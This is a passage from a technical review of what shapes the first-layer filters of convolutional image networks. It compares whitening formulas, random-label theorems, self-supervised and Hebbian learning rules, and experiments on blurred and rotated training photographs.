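The resulting correlation was 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 on five two-class tasks, such as telling dogs from frogs, and averaged 0.90 for five networks trained on ImageNet. For random starting weights, it was about 0.1.

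A wrong value of t can entirely remove the agreement between the formula and the trained network. In the worked example, the profiles after 20 and 200 steps have a correlation of −0.02. The fitted t is also not the number of steps the real network trained for. The formula therefore predicts a family of curves from the images, one for each t, and the trained network is needed to choose among them.

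The formula has only one adjustable number, t, so it could easily have failed to fit the 27 values. But the measured profiles mostly rise to a single peak and fall again, so other formulas with a movable peak might also fit them well. Choosing t on one dataset and using the same value on others would be a stricter test.

Another measurement, which requires no fitting, supports partial whitening. Chowers and Weiss measured how strongly the first layer's outputs at one position correlate with those at another. At a distance of ten pixels, the correlation is above 0.5 in the original image and was almost as high after random filters. Trained filters reduced it to about 0.2, while exact whitening would reduce it to 0.

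### Gaps in the derivation

The assumption that patches are uncorrelated is false for photographs, and the error is large when patches overlap. For example, suppose a row has 32 pixels, each with variance 1, and the correlation between pixels d apart is 0.9ᵈ. In a patch of two neighbouring pixels, the sum has 19 times the variance of the difference. Averaged over all 31 such patches, the difference is just the last pixel minus the first, divided by 31, because the other pixels cancel. The average sum has about 860 times the variance of the average difference.

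The linear network learns from these averages, so its profile should follow their variances rather than those of individual patches. The good fit to real networks must have another explanation. Perhaps the nonlinearity after the first layer prevents the cancellation. If it sets negative responses to zero, a light-to-dark edge in one place no longer cancels a dark-to-light edge elsewhere.

The chance correlations also stay noisy relative to their size as the data grows. Chowers and Weiss argue that with enough data, the size of b·uᵢ is very likely to be close to its expected value, but the expected value shrinks at the same rate as the random variation around it. For a single output, the standard deviation is 76% of the mean, whether there are a thousand images or a billion. One run of the linear network would therefore give a ragged profile instead of the formula's smooth curve.

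Averaging may reduce this variation in networks with many classes. If the filters drew equally on ten independent outputs, the variation would fall to about 23%. This could explain the smooth profiles on CIFAR-10, but it is a weaker explanation for the tasks with two classes, where the formula also fits.

The assumption of no correlation also needs some care for true labels. Chowers and Weiss measured the correlation between each class and the patch energy in each component (the squared response to that component). The values were close to zero for CIFAR-10 and for ten ImageNet classes. But the correlation expected by chance in 50,000 images is only about 0.0045, so a real correlation of 0.05 would be 11 times as large and still look negligible on a plot. The formula can still hold when there are real correlations, if they are of similar size for all components.

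Finally, the model keeps the output weights fixed. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis, 2023) presents another theory of linear convolutional networks, in which learning passes through ordered stages that depend on both the dataset and the network. The smooth progress described by the formula may therefore not apply even to all linear networks.

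These gaps weaken the formula as a derivation from first principles, but they don't affect its agreement with trained networks or the experiments that Chowers and Weiss ran to test the explanation.

### Training with a frozen first layer

If classification required a particular energy profile, preventing the network from learning it should reduce accuracy. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 while keeping the first layer at its random starting values. In the deeper networks, this barely changed the loss or accuracy on training or new images. The effect was larger in shallower networks.

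A network can therefore reach a low training loss without the usual first-layer profile, at least if it is deep, but gradient descent produces the profile anyway. This is evidence against the idea that networks learn these filters because the task requires them.

The layer is probably easy to replace partly because of its size. Its 64 random filters are more than enough to span the 27 dimensions of a patch, so they discard little information, and later layers can recombine their outputs. A first layer with only a few filters, or with much larger ones, might be harder to replace.

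The choice of fixed filters can still affect how quickly the network learns. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) used a first layer that whitens patches of 2 × 2 pixels. Its 24 filters are the 12 principal components of the patches, scaled so that their outputs have equal variance, and the negatives of these 12. Computing the filters requires no labels, and they stay fixed during training. With this layer, the network reached 94% accuracy after 21 passes through the training images instead of 45.

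The whitening layer corresponds to the formula's limit as training time goes to infinity. Jordan's result suggests that whitening makes optimization easier, even if a network can eventually do without it. He did not test a frozen random layer, so part of the gain could come from other differences between the two set-ups, such as the learned biases on the fixed filters.

Filters computed from the images have a smaller effect when they serve only as starting weights. In *Pre-Warm*, Martnishn (2026) used a network with two convolutional layers and replaced half of the 32 random starting filters in the first layer with principal components of patches from the first batch of images, then trained all the weights. Accuracy rose by 0.98 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-100. In ResNet-20, a deeper network, the same method gave lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than random starting weights.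 This fits the evidence that a deep network gains little from particular filters in its first layer.

### Changing the labels or the images

Chowers and Weiss also changed the quantities that their explanation depends on. In one experiment, they made the labels depend on the patches. They chose a principal component, calculated each CIFAR-10 image's total patch energy in that component, and split the images into ten equal classes, from lowest energy to highest. Repeating this for all 27 components gave 27 datasets with the same photographs but different labels.

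When they used the 15th component, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random ones fell to about 0. The drop was larger for components that networks with random labels hardly learn. The images, architecture and optimizer were the same, so this is direct evidence that the labels can change the profile. The similarity between the profiles for true and random labels on ordinary datasets depends on the classes being mostly unrelated to patch energy.

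The linear theory does not fully account for this result. A linear network responds to a component's signed value, not its energy. Suppose a component takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the label is 1 for the high-energy values, −2 and 2, and 0 for the others. The average of value times label is (−2 + 2)/4 = 0, so there is no correlation for a linear network to learn. The real networks changed because their nonlinearities make them sensitive to energy. For them, the condition for consistent profiles is stricter than the theorem's.

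In the other experiment, Chowers and Weiss changed the images and kept the labels. They multiplied one principal component of every patch by a constant α, which changes its variance from λ² to α²λ². They also changed the spacing at which the first layer applies its filters, because neighbouring patches would otherwise overlap and give different values for the pixels they share. With the new variance, the formula still matched the trained profiles for both true and random labels.

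This is a demanding test because amplifying a component can raise or lower the network's sensitivity to it. In the worked example with t = 20, tripling the amplitude of the component with variance 0.01 raises its variance to 0.09 and the network's sensitivity to it from 0.95 to 2.0. Tripling the amplitude of the component with variance 0.1 raises its variance to 0.9 but lowers the sensitivity from 2.0 to 1.05. Amplifying the weaker component lets the network learn more of it in the same training time. The network had already learned most of the stronger component without the amplification, so it now needs smaller weights for it.

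The rescaling is a form of preprocessing, so the experiment shows that preprocessing affects level 1 in trained classifiers and that the variances predict the effect.

### Profiles and filter shapes

The formula cannot predict whether filters are localized. Rotating a filter set leaves its energy profile unchanged, so Gabor filters, spots and sinusoids can all fit the formula equally well. The formula also uses only the second-order statistics of the images, and the experiments with Gaussian images show that localization needs higher-order statistics. A correlation of 0.94 with a trained network is strong evidence about level 1, but almost no evidence about level 2 (localized and oriented shapes) or level 3 (the exact mix).

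The covariance matrix of the filters contains more information, since it also shows how sensitivities to different components vary together. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024) calculated its eigenvectors, the spatial patterns along which the filters vary most, for VGG networks. From the second layer on, these patterns were similar across layers, filter sizes and photograph collections. Training on ImageNet with random labels gave the same patterns, slightly distorted. The first layer had different patterns, so the similarity between later layers may not extend to it.

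The next section gives a theorem on when the filters and the patches share these eigenvectors. But even the full covariance matrix is not enough to identify Gabor filters. If W is the matrix with one filter per row and the mean is not subtracted, the covariance matrix is proportional to WᵀW, which stays the same when a rotation mixes the filters.

### A different formula for contrastive learning

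The training objective, like the number of training steps, may cause a peak at intermediate frequencies. Torralba and Weiss derive partial whitening for contrastive learning. Their objective has one term that rewards similar outputs for altered copies of an image and another that keeps the outputs for different images apart. The second term is lowest when the outputs are white.

If the alterations include added noise, these terms favour different frequencies. Whitening requires high sensitivity to fine waves, which have little power in photographs, but noise easily masks them. The best compromise is to whiten some frequencies and ignore the rest. For photographs, the network is then most sensitive to a middle range of frequencies.

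Torralba and Weiss calculate the compromise by distributing a fixed amount of output variance among the frequencies in small portions. Let Pₖ be the variance already given to frequency k, and let rₖ measure how much the alterations disturb it. Each portion goes to the frequency with the lowest value of

rₖ − q − q², where q = ε/(Pₖ + ε),

and ε is a constant from the objective. Suppose ε is 0.5, the total variance is 1, and three frequencies have r = 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5. Their values start at −1.8, −1.8 and −0.5, so the first two receive variance in turn. When each has 0.5, their values have risen to −0.55. This is still below −0.5, and the third frequency gets nothing.

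In this theory, the peak depends on the alterations and the power of each frequency, even if training reaches the optimum, whereas in the linear classifier it depends on when training stops. Two objectives can give similar profiles for different reasons, so the process that produced a peak at intermediate frequencies cannot be identified from the peak alone.

### Formulas that depend on labels

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, propose a formula in which the task plays a larger part. For each patch, they calculate the gradient of the network's output, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the prediction. They then multiply the gradient by its transpose and average over patches and images. They hypothesize that the resulting matrix is proportional to WᵀW.

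The correlation between the two matrices was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13, two similar networks trained on ImageNet. Beaglehole and colleagues also prove the relation for one step of gradient descent from zero weights, under some conditions on the later layers. The averaged matrix depends on the labels the network was trained on, because the trained network's output does.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a patch is Wᵀh, where h is the gradient with respect to the filter responses. The averaged matrix is then WᵀMW, where M is the average of hhᵀ. It is approximately proportional to WᵀW when M is close to a multiple of the identity, that is, when the later layers are about equally sensitive to every filter and the gradients for different filters are roughly uncorrelated. Some agreement is unsurprising because the filters appear on both sides of the formula, but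 it is not automatic, since Beaglehole and colleagues found lower correlations before training.

Unlike Chowers and Weiss's formula, this one needs the gradients of a trained network, so it cannot predict filters from the images before training. Beaglehole and colleagues partly avoided this problem with a kernel machine, which predicts labels from similarities between images and has no trained filters. They alternated between fitting it to the labels and using its average gradients to reweight the pixels in each patch. On photographs of house numbers, the main eigenvectors of the resulting matrix resembled edge detectors. On other datasets, they often resembled Gabor filters at several orientations.

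They conclude that edge detectors come from "the underlying nature of the task" rather than from a specific architecture. The experiment is stronger evidence against the role of a specific architecture than for the role of the task. It changed the network but kept the photographs paired with their labels, so it cannot show whether the photographs or the labels were responsible. In small patches, an edge detector also looks much like a broad sinusoid, so the resemblance is weak evidence of localization.

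*Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates first-layer filters from labeled data without training a network. The method starts from an identity for random variables. Suppose x is a standard Gaussian variable and y = f(bx), where f is an unknown smooth function. The average of xy is then b times the average slope of f, so multiplying inputs by labels and averaging gives b up to a constant factor.

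For images, Yang and colleagues replace x with the score S(X), which is the negative gradient of the log of the image's probability density. For Gaussian images, this is the image minus the mean image, multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix. They multiply each image's score by its label Y, average these products over the images, and arrange the average as a matrix with one row per patch position. The leading right singular vectors of this matrix give the estimated filters. As with the energy profile, the method cannot distinguish between filter sets that differ by a rotation.

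With random labels, the average of Y·S(X) tends to zero as the dataset grows, because the score has mean zero. The estimator would then reflect only chance correlations. With unlimited training, the linear network arrives at a similar expression, A⁻¹b, where A is the covariance and b is the average of patch times label. Chowers and Weiss assume that b contains only chance correlations, while Yang and colleagues rely on it containing real ones.

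Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated images and on slices from 1,059 brain scans, using 4 × 4 filters on patches that do not overlap. When they generated the labels from known filters, the method estimated those filters more accurately than networks trained with Adam, a common form of gradient descent. When the labels were real scores from a memory and reasoning test, the estimated filters also improved predictions. Brain scans are much more uniform than photographs, and the researchers assumed that the scans follow a Gaussian distribution, which leaves out the higher-order statistics that edges produce.

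## Changing the training task while keeping the images

Formulas that use the labels and formulas that ignore them can both fit trained networks, so a good fit does not show whether the task shapes the first layer. A more direct test is to train the same network on the same images for different tasks and compare the filters. If one task gave localized filters and another did not, that would be a difference in kind and would count against level 2 (localized and oriented shapes). Finer stripes or more colour detectors would be differences in degree, which concern only levels 1 and 3.

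Few experiments change the task alone, because many tasks come with their own augmentation (random alterations such as crops and colour changes), which also changes the input statistics. Replacing the true labels with random ones avoids this problem because the network can train on exactly the same pixels.

### A theorem about random labels

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, prove that if the patches are Gaussian with mean zero and the labels are random, the covariance matrix of the first-layer weights has the same eigenvectors as the covariance matrix of the patches. The weight covariance matrix describes how the weights vary together across filters and training runs.

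The proof relies on a symmetry. Each patch can be described by its values along the principal components. If we reverse the sign of one component, say the third, in every training patch, the new dataset is exactly as likely as the original because Gaussian data are symmetric. The change does not affect the labels, which are random and unrelated to the patches. If the starting weights favour no direction, reversing the third component of every starting filter also gives an equally likely set of filters.

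Every product w·x stays the same because the two sign changes cancel. The later layers therefore receive the same numbers and compute the same errors. The update to a first-layer filter is a sum of patches multiplied by these errors, so only the update's third component changes sign. After any number of steps, the second run has the same filters as the first, except that the third component has the opposite sign.

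A trained filter is therefore as likely to have values (a, b) on two principal components of the patches as (−a, b), so the average product of the two values is zero. Because this holds for every pair of components, the weights on different components are uncorrelated.

The argument works for any depth, loss, step size or number of classes. It requires independent, non-overlapping patches and a training procedure that treats all directions in patch space alike. Gradient descent with momentum meets this second condition, but an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of absolute weights) in the first layer does not. Maennel and colleagues also list Adam as suitable, but Adam scales the step for each weight separately. Its updates therefore depend on the pixel coordinates, so the proof does not cover it in general.

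Real labels can break the symmetry. In the earlier two-pixel example, reversing the sign of the difference between the pixels swaps them. If the label depended only on the left pixel, the swapped patches would have the wrong labels. Filters would tend to copy the left pixel, a direction halfway between the two principal components.

Photographs lack the symmetry the theorem requires, even with random labels, because reversing one of the sinusoids that make up an edge damages the edge. The theorem therefore does not guarantee alignment for them, and Maennel and colleagues tested for it experimentally.

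### Measuring alignment on photographs

Comparing eigenvectors directly is unreliable, because a little noise can rotate them a long way when two variances are almost equal. Maennel and colleagues instead use a misalignment score,

M = Σᵢ ( √( (vᵢᵀ Σ_w vᵢ)(vᵢᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ vᵢ) ) − 1 ),

where the vᵢ are the principal components of the patches and Σ_w is the covariance matrix of the weights. The score is zero if every vᵢ is an eigenvector of Σ_w and positive otherwise.

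If the weights have variances of 4 and 1 along two directions at 45 degrees to the principal components, each term is √(2.5 × 0.625) − 1 = 0.25, and the score is 0.5. With variances of 1.1 and 1, the same rotation gives a score of 0.002. The score is therefore close to zero for rotations that would be nearly impossible to detect in a finite set of filters.

If the weights have the same variance in every direction, the score is zero for any set of axes, so a low score alone doesn't show that training aligned the weights. Maennel and colleagues therefore also computed the score for a random set of axes.

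Maennel and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with either real or random labels, keeping the images, architecture, optimizer and training length the same and using no augmentation. The network had 256 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, followed by a layer of 64 units. With both real and random labels, the misalignment score for the principal components stayed much lower than the score for random axes throughout training. They suggest that real labels make little difference because such small patches are almost independent of the class.

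Chowers and Weiss found similar energy profiles under true and random labels. If the average filter is zero, the squared energy profile is the diagonal of Σ_w in the basis of the principal components. Alignment means that the off-diagonal entries are zero, so the profile then determines the whole covariance matrix.

As explained earlier, even the full covariance matrix does not determine the filters' shapes, so a low misalignment score does not show whether the filters are localized.

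In another experiment, Maennel and colleagues pooled the 5 × 5 filters from 70 wide residual networks trained with random labels. The leading eigenvectors of the weights resembled single principal components of the image patches, or blends of two. This resemblance was not visible in the individual filters. The weaker eigenvectors are less certain. When they compared two groups of 30 networks, the groups' leading eigenvectors had an overlap of 0.974 (1 would be a perfect match), but their twelfth eigenvectors had only 0.645.

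### Replacing trained filters with random draws

Training on random labels can make a network learn faster when it later trains on new images. To find out why, Maennel and colleagues replaced the trained first-layer filters with random draws from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix. They also rescaled the weights to their original overall size, because larger weights can speed up learning on their own.

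The network with the random draws learned at almost the same speed as the one with the trained filters, for both real and random labels. The benefit in this small network therefore came from the covariance of the filters, and any further structure in their shapes made no measurable difference. But the filters covered only 3 × 3 pixels, which leaves little room for such structure, so the experiment does not show whether the same would be true of AlexNet's 11 × 11 filters.

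Maennel and colleagues constructed useful starting filters from the images alone. They took the eigenvectors from the data, assumed plausible variances for the weights, and repeated the process layer by layer. Initializing the first layer this way raised training accuracy after 1,000 steps on real labels from 58% to 61%, and initializing three layers raised it to 68%. Test accuracy rose less, from 53% to 56%.

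### Supervised and self-supervised tasks

A network trained on random labels still has to sort images into classes. Self-supervised tasks change the goal more, because the targets come from the images themselves. In the contrastive networks of Torralba and Weiss, simple alterations to the images led to sinusoidal filters and stronger ones led to localized filters, which is the clearest case of a change in task producing a different kind of filter.

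Other self-supervised tasks can also produce Gabor-like edge detectors and colour blobs. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) trained AlexNet with several self-supervised methods on a single image, and the first-layer filters closely resembled those from supervised training. The study then froze the first two layers and retrained the rest of the network on labelled ImageNet photographs. With two of the methods, DeepCluster and BiGAN, accuracy came close to that of the fully supervised network.

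This comparison changed the images as well as the task, so it cannot measure the effect of the task alone. The filters were still similar, though, which suggests that classifying objects is unnecessary for learning edge and colour detectors, at least in AlexNet.

*A Survey on Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2020) describes a common check, which compares first-layer filters from contrastive and supervised networks to estimate how well the contrastive method works. If many tasks lead to similar filters, a match is little evidence that the network has learned anything useful in its deeper layers.

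*Improving Medical Image Classification in Noisy Labels Using Only Self-supervised Pretraining* (2023) trained ResNet18 with different tasks on the same two collections of medical images, one of chest X-rays and one of stained tissue. The tasks included ordinary classification, predicting how far an image had been rotated, solving jigsaw puzzles made from an image's tiles, and SimCLR, a contrastive method.

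The jigsaw task and a variant of it gave more Gabor-like filters than the other tasks. However, starting from these filters gave no substantial advantage when the network later learned from partly incorrect labels.

This is weak evidence that the task affects how many filters look like Gabor filters, even when the images and architecture are the same. The study shows only 16 randomly chosen filters for each task and does not measure their shapes. The tasks also alter the pixels in different ways. For example, the jigsaw task cuts an image into shuffled tiles, which creates sharp vertical and horizontal borders that the original does not contain. The jigsaw filters may therefore reflect the altered images rather than the goal of solving the puzzle.

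*The Shape of Events* (2026) examines a different change of objective, distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the class probabilities, or soft labels, of a teacher network. For the first layer of ResNet-34, it measures spatial autocorrelation, which is high when neighbouring weights are similar, and the correlation between channels.

Students trained only on soft labels had smoother filters and a channel correlation of 0.747. When the objective also included ordinary classification, the correlation was 0.544, close to that of a network trained without a teacher. The soft-label network still had Gabor-like edge detectors, so the difference is one of degree.

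The study concludes that the classification loss dominates the first layer when both objectives are present. This result is more specific than a visual comparison could show. However, the teacher's soft labels came from a different visual domain, and the result isolates the effect of the objective only if all the networks were trained on the same images with the same augmentation.

### Adversarial training and masked reconstruction

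In adversarial training, a network learns from images with small changes chosen to make it fail. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that this makes the representations (internal patterns of responses) of supervised and contrastive networks more alike. However, networks can have similar representations in later layers without having the same first-layer filters. *CNN Filter DB* (2022), a collection of trained filters, includes filters from many classifiers in RobustBench, a benchmark for networks that resist such changes.

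A linear model suggests how adversarial training might affect the first layer. Suppose one component of the patches has variance 1 and another has variance 0.001. For both to influence the output equally, the filter needs a weight of 1 on the first and about 32 on the second. Changing the first component by 0.1 then changes the output by 0.1, but changing the second by the same amount changes the output by 3.2.

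Adversarial training should therefore discourage large weights on fine waves, which have little variance in photographs. This would make the filters less sensitive to high frequencies, a difference in degree at level 1. A deep network could also reduce this vulnerability in its later layers, so testing the prediction requires measuring the filters directly.

Masked reconstruction is another task without labels. The network receives an image with some patches hidden and learns to fill them in. This task is often used with vision transformers, which divide an image into non-overlapping patches, commonly 16 × 16 pixels. The first layer multiplies every patch by the same matrix, called the patch embedding. Each row of this matrix is a linear filter and can be viewed as an image, like a filter in AlexNet.

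This layout satisfies one condition of the alignment theorem, because the patches do not overlap. But the theorem does not apply directly, because neighbouring patches in photographs are still correlated and training often uses Adam.

The image statistics suggest that patch embeddings might be more sensitive to low frequencies after masked reconstruction than after classification. Low frequencies account for most of the variance in photographs, and visible patches reveal more about the broad brightness of a hidden patch than about its fine detail. If the loss is squared pixel error, the network reduces it most by representing low frequencies accurately. Normalizing the patches or predicting something other than pixels could weaken this effect. The argument concerns only level 1.

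### Different ways to compute the updates

The learning rule can change while the objective stays the same. Backpropagation calculates exactly how each weight affects the error, while some rules inspired by the brain only estimate this effect. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, add small random changes to the activity of units and measure how the output responds. One version allows changes in every direction, and another restricts them to the directions in which the activity normally varies.

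AlexNet was trained on the same ImageNet images with backpropagation and with both versions. The settings for updating the weights were generally the same. Accuracy was highest with backpropagation and lowest with unrestricted noise.

A network can therefore learn to classify photographs without calculating the gradient exactly. The experiment does not test the effect of the objective, because all three networks learned to classify the same images. On average, noise correlation gives the true gradient multiplied by the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the result points in the same direction as the gradient used by backpropagation. The first-layer filters should therefore be similar, at least with enough noise samples to estimate the gradient accurately.

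The four learning rules in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* differ more, and include feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights, and a rule based on spike timing. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 38.8% to 75.0%. The study also measured how closely the first layer's responses to photographs matched brain scans of human V1. The correlation was 0.022 after backpropagation and 0.009 after feedback alignment.

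These scores do not show whether the filters had different shapes. Feedback alignment and the spike-timing rule also started with weights about 2.4 times as large as the others', so part of the difference in scores could come from the starting weights rather than the learning rule.

### Hard and soft competition

Hebbian networks provide the strongest evidence that a change of learning rule can alter the types of filter in a convolutional network. Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, introduce a multilayer version of SoftHebb, in which the filters compete for each patch without labels or error signals. If filter k has the weighted sum u_k, its share of the response is

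y_k = exp(u_k/τ) / Σ_l exp(u_l/τ),

where the temperature τ controls how soft the competition is. With weighted sums of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the first filter gets practically everything, which is hard competition.

The basic weight change is

Δw_k = η y_k (x − u_k w_k).

The rule applies this change directly to the filter with the largest sum, which makes that filter more similar to the patch. The multilayer version reverses the sign for all the other filters, which makes them less similar to the patch. This reversed change is greatest for filters whose sums were nearly the largest.

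Hard competition without this reversal produced simple Gabor-like filters on CIFAR-10. According to Journé and colleagues, the winner-take-all network in *Hebbian learning with gradients* (2021) did too. SoftHebb instead learned a mix of simple filters and more complex patterns.

The length of a filter's weight vector helps distinguish the two types of filter. For positive u_k, the basic rule moves this length towards 1, because each step changes the squared length by about 2η y_k u_k (1 − |w_k|²). Reversing the sign of the update moves the length away from 1. Journé and colleagues found that the simple Gabor-like filters had a length of 1, while many of the more complex ones did not. Both types appeared together at temperatures around 1, where accuracy was also highest.

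This fits Brito and Gerstner's earlier finding that reversing the sign of a suitable learning rule stops it from producing edge detectors. A SoftHebb filter learns with the normal sign on patches it wins and with the reversed sign on the rest. Filters that rarely win may therefore develop other patterns, although Journé and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

They also measured how useful the filters were by training a linear classifier on the output of a single convolutional layer and comparing four ways of choosing that layer's filters.

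| First-layer filters | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 72.4% |
| SoftHebb | 71.1% |
| Random | 63.9% |
| Hard competition | 62.7% |

The Gabor-like filters produced by hard competition were slightly less useful than random ones. Such filters are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good classification.

The comparison with backpropagation is not perfectly controlled. The layer sizes were the same, but the backpropagation network used a different activation function because it performed worse with SoftHebb's. SoftHebb also learned its filters in one pass through the images, while supervised training took 50.

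Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with more variants. SoftHebb again learned few standard Gabor filters in the first layer, and many of its filters were solid colour detectors or chequerboards. An earlier hard-competition model learned sharp, Gabor-like edges. Their own model, which combines hard competition with the BCM rule and inhibition between neighbouring positions, learned both sharp edges and varied colour detectors. Backpropagation produced more regular vertical, horizontal and colour patterns.

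They also compared the distributions of first-layer weights. These were approximately normal for SoftHebb and backpropagation, and had two peaks for the earlier hard-competition model. In their own model, most weights were close to zero and a few were large. These distributions don't include the positions of the weights, so a localized filter and a scattered one could have the same distribution.

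Their model and the backpropagation network both averaged 75.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the second half of classifier training. The two models had the same basic architecture but clearly different first-layer filters, so similar performance does not imply a similar mix at level 3.

The cause of the difference is harder to identify, because Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón whitened the images only for hard competition. Whitening favours sharp, localized filters, as Coates and colleagues found with k-means, and it changes how the weights look when displayed.

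Whitening is probably not the whole explanation. Journé and colleagues found a similar contrast between hard and soft competition, and they describe standardizing their images rather than whitening them. A cleaner test would train both rules on the same preprocessed images and measure the localization and orientation of every filter.

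## Changing the images while keeping the training task

Blurring or rotating a photograph leaves its label correct, so researchers can change the input statistics while keeping the classification task, architecture and optimizer the same. If the filters then change, the images must have some influence. The change supports the stronger claim that image statistics determine the filters only if researchers could have calculated it in advance from the altered images.

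### Blurred photographs

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The Gaussian's standard deviation σ sets how wide an area the average covers. Blur removes fine detail but leaves low-frequency patterns almost intact.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained three versions of each of eight convolutional architectures, including AlexNet and VGG16, to classify greyscale ImageNet photographs. The first version saw only sharp photographs. For the second, 69% of the photographs were sharp and most of the rest were slightly blurred, to imitate everyday human vision. The third saw equal proportions of photographs at five blur levels (σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels).

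They then presented gratings of different frequencies to each network and recorded which grating produced the strongest response in each convolutional unit. Units responded most strongly to the highest frequencies in the sharp-trained networks, to intermediate frequencies in the weak-blur networks, and to the lowest frequencies in the strong-blur networks.

The variances of the blurred patches predict this direction. Blur multiplies the variance of a wave with f cycles per pixel by exp(−4π²σ²f²). On average across the five levels of strong blur, a wave with a 32-pixel cycle keeps 69% of its variance, while a wave with a 4-pixel cycle keeps 22%. In Chowers and Weiss's formula, the first layer is most sensitive to components with a certain variance, which depends on the step size and training time. Blur lowers the variance of every wave, so a broader wave has that variance after blurring. If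 variance in sharp photographs falls as 1/f² and sensitivity peaks at a cycle of 4 pixels, strong blur should move the peak to a cycle of about 7 pixels.

Jang and Tong's results agree with the direction of this prediction but do not test its size, because the average preferred frequency of the units is not the same as the peak of the energy profile. Blur also makes fine detail less reliable for recognizing objects, so training on the object labels could also lead the network to use lower frequencies. Repeating the experiment with random labels would separate the two explanations.

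### Blur at the start of training

Newborn babies see only coarse detail. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) imitated this by training a network to recognize faces from blurred photographs first and sharp ones later. Its filters combined information over larger areas of the image than those of networks that started with sharp photographs.

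Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment with a variant of AlexNet. They trained one network for 250 passes through photographs blurred with σ = 4 and then for 250 passes through sharp ones. They trained another for 500 passes through sharp photographs. The network that started with blurred photographs again had wider filters, even though both networks spent the second half of training on identical images.

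Training time may explain this difference. With σ = 4, a wave with an 8-pixel cycle keeps only about 0.005% of its variance. A network can learn almost nothing about such fine waves during the blurred stage, so the one that starts with blur has half as much time to learn them. In Chowers and Weiss's formula, halving the training time moves the peak to a component with twice the variance, which in photographs is a wave about 1.4 times as broad. If this is the cause, the difference should shrink as training on sharp photographs continues. Another possibility is that the later layers adapt to the broad filters, leaving little error to drive further changes in those filters.

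The wider filters did not improve performance in Katzhendler and Weinshall's tests. A network trained on a mix of blurred and sharp faces throughout was more accurate at every level of blur than the one that started with blurred faces. Features learned only from sharp faces also transferred better to new faces and to indoor scenes.

In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025), Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues changed both the sharpness and colour of the training images. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet for 100 passes with blurred grey photographs, then for 100 passes with sharp colour ones. They trained a control network on sharp colour photographs for all 200 passes. In the main experiment, they enlarged the first-layer filters to 22 × 22 pixels and reduced their number to 48, which made their shapes easier to measure.

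The network that started with degraded images had first-layer filters with lower frequencies and less colour. Many filters were both broad and nearly colourless, a combination absent from the control network. The results were similar across five sets of starting weights and with AlexNet's usual 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels. The broad filters also affected the network's decisions. The network tended to classify objects by overall shape rather than texture, and it lost this tendency when the researchers removed the quarter of its filters least sensitive to colour.

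A network trained only on grey images cannot learn colour detectors, whatever its labels are. A grey image has the same value in all three colour channels. Each weight change is the pixel value multiplied by an error signal, so the weights for the three channels change by the same amount, and any differences between them come from the random starting weights. In the 2025 experiment, colour detectors could only start to form halfway through training.

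### Rotated photographs and shifted colours

Horizontal and vertical edges are more common in photographs than diagonal ones. In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, Henderson and Serences (2021) tested whether this imbalance affects a network's orientation preferences. They rotated the ImageNet photographs by 0, 22.5 or 45 degrees and trained four VGG16 networks on each version. They faded out the borders with a circular mask, because the square frame would otherwise add horizontal and vertical edges to every image.

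The study used Fisher information to measure how precisely each layer represents orientation. For one unit, Fisher information is the squared slope of its average response with respect to orientation, divided by the variance of its responses. A high value means a small rotation is easy to detect.

In the middle and deep layers, Fisher information peaked near the orientations most common in the training photographs, and more units preferred these orientations than others. When the photographs were rotated, the peaks moved with them, which is strong evidence that the images cause the preference. However, the first four to six layers had little or no preference, so the experiment provides little evidence about early filters.

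The test images may have hidden a first-layer preference for horizontal or vertical orientations, because they contained mostly broad waves and VGG16's filters cover only 3 × 3 pixels. When Henderson and Serences showed gratings with a 4-pixel cycle to a network trained on ordinary photographs, many first-layer units did prefer these orientations. But the square pixel grid could also have caused this preference.

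The statistics of the photographs predicted the position of the peaks better than their shape. Under a theory in which a network conveys as much information as possible, Fisher information should be proportional to the square of an orientation's frequency, so an orientation that is twice as common should have four times the information. In the deep layers, the information instead peaked about 5 degrees to either side of the most common orientations and dipped in between. Many units respond most strongly at the most common orientations, where a small rotation changes their responses little.

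Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, trained networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. Sensitivity to diagonal orientations increased, but some of the extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical orientations remained. They attribute what remained partly to the architecture.

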